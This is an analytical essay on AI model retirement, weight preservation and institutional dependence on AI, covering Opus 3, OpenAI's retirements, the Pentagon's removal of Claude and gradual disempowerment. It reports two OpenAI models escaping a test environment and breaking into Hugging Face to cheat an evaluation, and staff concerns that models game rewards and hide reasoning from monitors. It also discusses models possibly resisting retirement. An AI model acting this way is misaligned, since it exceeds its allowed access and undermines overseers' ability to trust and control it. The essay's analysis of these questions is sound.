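Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, after announcing the retirement in June 2025. All paying subscribers to its chat service can still use the model, and developers can apply for access. Approving developers one at a time probably protects Anthropic from sudden peaks in demand.

Anthropic says it started with Opus 3 because many users loved the model and researchers found it especially interesting. Opus 3 was the company's best-aligned model when it came out in March 2024, and Anthropic describes it as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues. These reasons concern the model's usefulness to other people, if usefulness includes enjoyment and research.

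Anthropic was also concerned for the model itself. Before the retirement, staff interviewed Opus 3 about what it wanted. The model replied that it was "at peace" with its retirement but would like to keep sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and promised to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months. Employees review and post the essays without editing them.

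Opus 3 had not asked to stay in service, at least in the answers that Anthropic published, and what it did ask for cost very little. Anthropic presents both the continued access and the blog as good for users, researchers and models, so its motives can't be separated completely. But concern for models' welfare gives no obvious reason to begin with the model that people liked best. The continued access is easier to explain by the value of Opus 3 to others, and the blog by concern for the model.

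The interviews are weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything. Anthropic concedes that the setting can bias the answers. Mowshowitz quotes some critics who think Claude models are more guarded with Anthropic's staff and who would like outsiders to conduct some of the interviews. In an earlier trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its own retirement and asked for more support for the users who would miss it. Anthropic then published a page of advice for those users.

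Users' affection was not enough to keep another model in the same family running. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a mock funeral that about 200 people held for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse in August 2025. One of them gave a eulogy for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had shut down on July 21 and did not bring back.

Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, stayed in regular service longer than Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic retired it in April 2026, about 25 months after its version date, compared with 22 months for Opus and 17 for Sonnet. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a small model needs fewer machines, so it can be worth running with less demand.

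### Objections to the promise to keep weights

Opus 3 is an exception, but Anthropic's promise to preserve weights covers every model it has released. People can support the promise without believing that models have interests. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismisses the welfare argument as science fiction but is completely in favor of archiving weights.

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts most of Anthropic's reasons for preserving models, including some caution about welfare, but rejects the safety argument. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to resist retirement if they expect the company to preserve them. Häggström replies in *On model weight preservation* that a company should never have deployed an AI that it has to placate. This is reasonable advice about future systems, but it doesn't help much with models already released, where an inexpensive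 promise may reduce an existing risk.

Häggström's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic should not have made a promise it might have to break. Anthropic might discover, months after releasing a model, that the model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. If the company kept the weights, someone might steal them, or an AI might copy them out. Häggström argues that Anthropic should then break its promise.

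A reader of his essay suggested, as a compromise, that researchers study the dangerous model on computers with no network connection and delete it by a fixed date. They could then learn from the model for a while, but at some risk. Anthropic's promise, as published, has no exception for dangerous models.

### Retirements in late 2026

OpenAI now retires models from ChatGPT much faster than it did GPT-4o. The dates below come from OpenAI's notices and press reports, and each version date is the one in the model's name.

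| Model | First version | Leaves ChatGPT | Last date for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 13, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| o3 | April 2025 | August 26, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 11, 2026 | April 1, 2027 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | October 14, 2026 | None announced |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | December 23, 2026 | None announced |

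OpenAI is replacing GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT with GPT-6.2 Sol and says it has to retire older versions to make room for new ones, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026). Paying subscribers have a few weeks to switch.

Hundreds of posts on X and Reddit have asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans consider the replacement inferior. Their complaints are more practical than those about GPT-4o's retirement. Some say the new model shortens texts too much and loses nuance, and others trust GPT-5.6 more for cybersecurity work. Infobae reports that OpenAI expects people to change their minds about the new model.

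Developers usually keep access to a model for longer than ChatGPT's users do. GPT-5.1 was in ChatGPT for about four months but will be available to developers for more than sixteen. GPT-5.5 also stayed available to developers after it left ChatGPT, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the difference, but developers have a stronger case for keeping a model. They pay for each use, so a model they rely on keeps earning OpenAI money, and they may need months to test and rewrite their software. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can continue an old conversation with a new model, as it did when it retired GPT-5.1.

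Even developers can't be sure how much notice they will get before a model is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. On October 14, it announced that it would retire the last two versions of GPT-4o in three months. A developer complained on the company's forum that this was less than the required notice.

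Anthropic guarantees only 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It shut down Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 61 days after announcing the retirement. Apart from the Claude 3 family, the other Claude models it has retired since late 2025 were shut down 12 to 16 months after their version dates. No protest on the scale of #keep4o accompanied these retirements, and the steady schedule suggests that new releases determined the timing.

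### How often the weights survive

By December 5, 2026, Anthropic had listed 20 model versions as retired. It has promised to keep the weights of all of them, but Opus 3 is the only one it has announced it will keep available to subscribers. The company hopes to make other past models available again at some point.

The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and outsiders can't check that the files exist. Mowshowitz suggests that the company also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes.

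OpenAI has not answered the campaigners' request for a similar promise, but its actions show that it doesn't delete a model as soon as it withdraws it. It restored GPT-4o within days in August 2025, and it could not offer dedicated capacity after a shutdown without the weights. This fits Caswell's report that companies almost never erase retired models. Outsiders can't tell exactly how often companies delete them, because companies list the models they stop serving but not the files they keep.

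A stored model can be run again, but only if someone with the right to run it chooses to. The GPT-4o campaigners don't have that right. Once the last two versions on OpenAI's list shut down in January, developers who can't arrange dedicated capacity will depend on OpenAI to keep the weights and to decide that running them is worth the hardware it takes.

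## Institutions that come to depend on a system

Most people who lost GPT-4o could talk to its successor the same day. An institution that has built software, procedures and staff training around a model can't switch so quickly. It may keep the model because no alternative would add as much value, or only because removing it would cost too much, even if it wouldn't choose that model when starting again.

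In the example of H, A and B, H nets 1 more a year with B than with A. If H already runs A and switching to B costs 10, H would need ten years to recover that cost. If H could earn 5 percent a year by investing the money elsewhere, recovering the cost would take a little over 14 years. At 10 percent, H would never recover it.

A's supplier can take advantage of this. If H expects to need the service for five more years, moving to B would gain H 5 and cost it 10, so the supplier could raise A's annual price by almost 1 without losing H.

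The cost of switching can also grow. Suppose H will need the service for 15 years, so switching today would gain 15 and cost 10. If H waits three years while its staff build more tools on A, and the cost rises to 16, switching would gain only 12 and would no longer be worthwhile.

A switching cost protects an AI system for less time when its competitors are improving quickly. If B's lead over A grew by 1 every year, the benefits to H of switching would add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 after four years, and H would recover the cost in four years instead of ten.

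### Software that outlives its machines

Old government software can run for decades after its owners decide they want to replace it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name their three systems most in need of modernization. In GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, a report from July 2025, the auditors scored the 69 systems that the agencies named and picked out the 11 worst. These were about 23 to 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to run. They include:

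| What the system does | Age of system | Age of oldest hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Manages defense contracts | 60 years | 2 years |
| Processes taxes | 59 years | 1 year |
| Supports clinics and patient administration | 55 years | 1 year |
| Supports radiation monitoring | 51 years | 16 years |
| Supports dams and power plants | 23 years | 23 years |

In the oldest cases, the agencies have replaced the machines but kept the programs. An AI model's weights could similarly move from one generation of chips to the next, as long as someone paid to keep the surrounding software working.

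Eight of the 11 systems use outdated programming languages, and fewer and fewer people know how to maintain such systems. Seven have security weaknesses that the agencies can't fix without modernizing the systems.

The agencies know about these problems, but replacement is slow and can fail. Of the ten critical systems GAO identified in 2019, agencies had finished modernizing only three by February 2025. They expected one of the others to take until 2035. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its health records, and it abandoned the first three attempts. It installed the fourth system at five medical centers, then paused the rollout in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians were unhappy with it.

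The expected savings can also be slow to arrive. GAO found that 24 projects that received money from a federal modernization fund were expected to save about $756 million, but had saved about $14.8 million by December 2023.

GAO was looking for the worst systems, so these cases are extreme. The $754 million isn't all waste, because the agencies would also have to pay to run replacements. Still, the record suggests that institutions can easily underestimate the cost of switching. If H budgets 10 for the move to B and has to abandon the first attempt after spending 8, the move costs 18 in total, and H keeps running A during the delay.

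These agencies can keep their old programs for so long because they control them. Most institutions that use a leading AI model only rent access, which the owner can end however much they depend on the model. According to GAO, the Federal Aviation Administration's modernization projects can take more than 12 years on average, while Anthropic guarantees only 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Being hard to replace therefore protects a model only if the institution using it holds the weights, has a long contract or pays enough that the owner wants to keep the model running.

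Replacing one AI model with another may also be easier than replacing an old tax program. Both models accept instructions in ordinary language, whereas some of the tax program's rules may exist only in code that few people can read.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to drop Anthropic, an AI supplier it relied on. The department had begun using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By early 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems.

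Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

A Pentagon memo dated March 6 gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had the same period to stop using them on defense work. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

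In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), staff and contractors described the difficulty of replacing Claude. Some staff had gone back to searching large data sets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, but the order to stop using Claude allowed only six. Some users were delaying the switch because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle.

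Contractors also couldn't always tell whether their software contained anything from Anthropic. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected many requests for exemptions, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*.

The Defense Department missed its deadline for removing Anthropic's products by only a few weeks. On September 10, its technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that the transition was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, the department said it had stopped using the products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The removal took about seven months.

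These reports of progress come from the department, which had good reason to make the removal look easy. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, but people who spoke to Military Times in March considered Claude superior. Another official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That difference is mostly due to the limits of the government's AI platform, on which the official couldn't build agents or connect AI to an email inbox.

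The difficulty of switching kept Claude in the department for about seven more months but didn't prevent its removal. Rival models could do similar work, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal when the talks with Anthropic broke down. The people who ordered the removal also bore little of the daily inconvenience. One official called the change wasteful but told Military Times that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

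Anthropic lost an important customer but kept running Claude for everyone else. The dispute is therefore evidence about how much an institution's dependence on a supplier keeps it from leaving, but only indirect evidence about whether an owner would retire a model.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, and neither stopped the removal. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtained vital AI technology during a war, and they gave less weight to the financial harm to one company. Anthropic had pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to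 keep supplying it for up to six months.

The two courts later reached different results under different laws, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. On August 27, a federal judge in California set aside a designation made under a law that covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On September 25, the Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one, under a law that also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motives, had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, saying the law doesn't cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

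The department can therefore continue to exclude Claude, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

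Even if Anthropic wins, the department may not return to Claude, because it has moved its work to other models and would have to switch again.

### Companies that rely on their own models

AI companies are becoming dependent on the systems they build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

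OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents' work also needs checking, because tasks that look finished can contain serious mistakes.

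In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, or about $50,000 over a month of 21 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. Running the agents probably costs OpenAI less than those prices, but when computing is scarce, whatever its staff use is unavailable to paying customers.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff how much of their team's computing and, separately, how much of its headcount they would trade to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of computing and 40 percent of headcount.

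Nobody actually had to give up a colleague, so the answers may be exaggerated. The survey also compared having the best agents with losing them. Staff would probably give up much less to keep one particular model if they could use last month's version or a competitor's instead. The survey is good evidence that OpenAI would keep using AI agents, but it provides little evidence of how long any one model will last.

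As people rely more on AI agents, the human help that agents replace can disappear. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were asking colleagues for less help on an internal channel, and that one team had ended the support sessions its staff used to run. The team could easily restart those sessions now, but it would be harder after several years in which nobody had practiced solving those problems.

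On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI question whether the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some want to stop training new ones. The employees worry that models learn to game the rewards they receive in training and increasingly hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them.

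A company may therefore consider a model too dangerous to sell but too useful to switch off. Axios reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A model that can help with such work can be very valuable even without customers. Keeping it internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the model could still deceive the company's own staff. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a possible compromise, in which companies would offer the strongest models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

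Even a serious incident didn't reduce OpenAI's reliance on agents. In July, two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI first responded by devoting more staff time to making its systems safer, rather than by giving them up. The median researcher's use of agents rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. However, the models that escaped may not be the ones that staff use every day, so OpenAI may not have faced a choice between safety and a tool it depended on.

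### How reliance can weaken control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that reliance on AI could grow until people can no longer steer the institutions that govern their lives, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument begins with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people's work. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and keep their cooperation, even if it isn't democratic. If AI does most of the work, that reason becomes weaker.

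Suppose a government raises 80 percent of its revenue by taxing wages and 20 percent by taxing AI companies. If voters want to restrict AI, the government risks losing at most a fifth of its revenue by agreeing. If the shares are reversed, the same restrictions put up to four-fifths of its revenue at risk, while a general strike threatens only a fifth. Voters still have the same legal rights, but the government has much more to lose by doing what they want.

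Competition makes reliance hard to avoid. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose business to a faster and cheaper rival. Companies and workers also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes it harder to go back to relying on people. Companies that profit from AI can also spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its designers intended.

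This argument is about what happens to people, and only part of it applies to whether an AI keeps running. People who can't control an institution also can't make it drop an AI, even one that harms them more than it helps. But an institution that can't do without AI doesn't need any particular model. The competition that leads institutions to replace human workers would also lead them to replace older models, probably faster.

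*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. These assumptions could conflict. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy. If people lost their incomes, many AI companies would lose customers and might have less money to develop new systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to control a growing share of spending, but that share would have to grow quickly enough to make up for the lost customers.

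The Pentagon dispute shows that leaders could still remove an AI system that many of their staff wanted to keep. But they replaced it mainly with other AI systems, so the department never had to show that it could manage without AI.

### Keeping the choice open

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that institutions can prepare to lose a system by keeping a backup, buying from several suppliers and rehearsing the removal. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind its competitors. The department now uses models from several companies.

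Preparing to leave a system is worth the cost if an institution is likely enough to have to leave. Suppose H pays 1 a year to keep B connected and tested, which reduces the cost of leaving A from 10 to 3. This saves 7 if H has to leave, so it is worthwhile if the chance of having to leave is above about 14 percent a year. Even if nothing goes wrong, H benefits because it can move to a system worth 1 a year more and recover the cost of moving in three years instead of ten, and because A's supplier has less room to raise its price.

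H could rehearse a removal by switching A off for a day and doing the work without it. This might reveal dependencies that nobody knew about, like those that worried the Pentagon's contractors. H would also need a written plan. GAO looks for a timetable, a description of the work and a decision about what will happen to the old system. Only three of the 11 old federal systems had plans with all of these, and the 60-year-old defense system had no plan.

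Preparing to replace A removes some of the protection A gets from being hard to replace. But, like a working off switch, that preparation could also persuade H to keep a system that would otherwise be too risky.

Having several AI suppliers doesn't help if all their models share a fault. The concerns about gamed rewards and hidden reasoning, for example, involve both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a government suspended every model with that fault, H would need people who could still do the work.

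Keeping those people is expensive, and competition discourages it. If the extra staff would cost more than a company's yearly profit, it can't afford them unless it raises its prices, and then it may lose customers to rivals that have no such staff. A regulator could require every company in the industry to keep enough trained people, so that none would be at a disadvantage. Customers would pay more, and the rule would be hard to maintain if foreign competitors didn't have to follow it.
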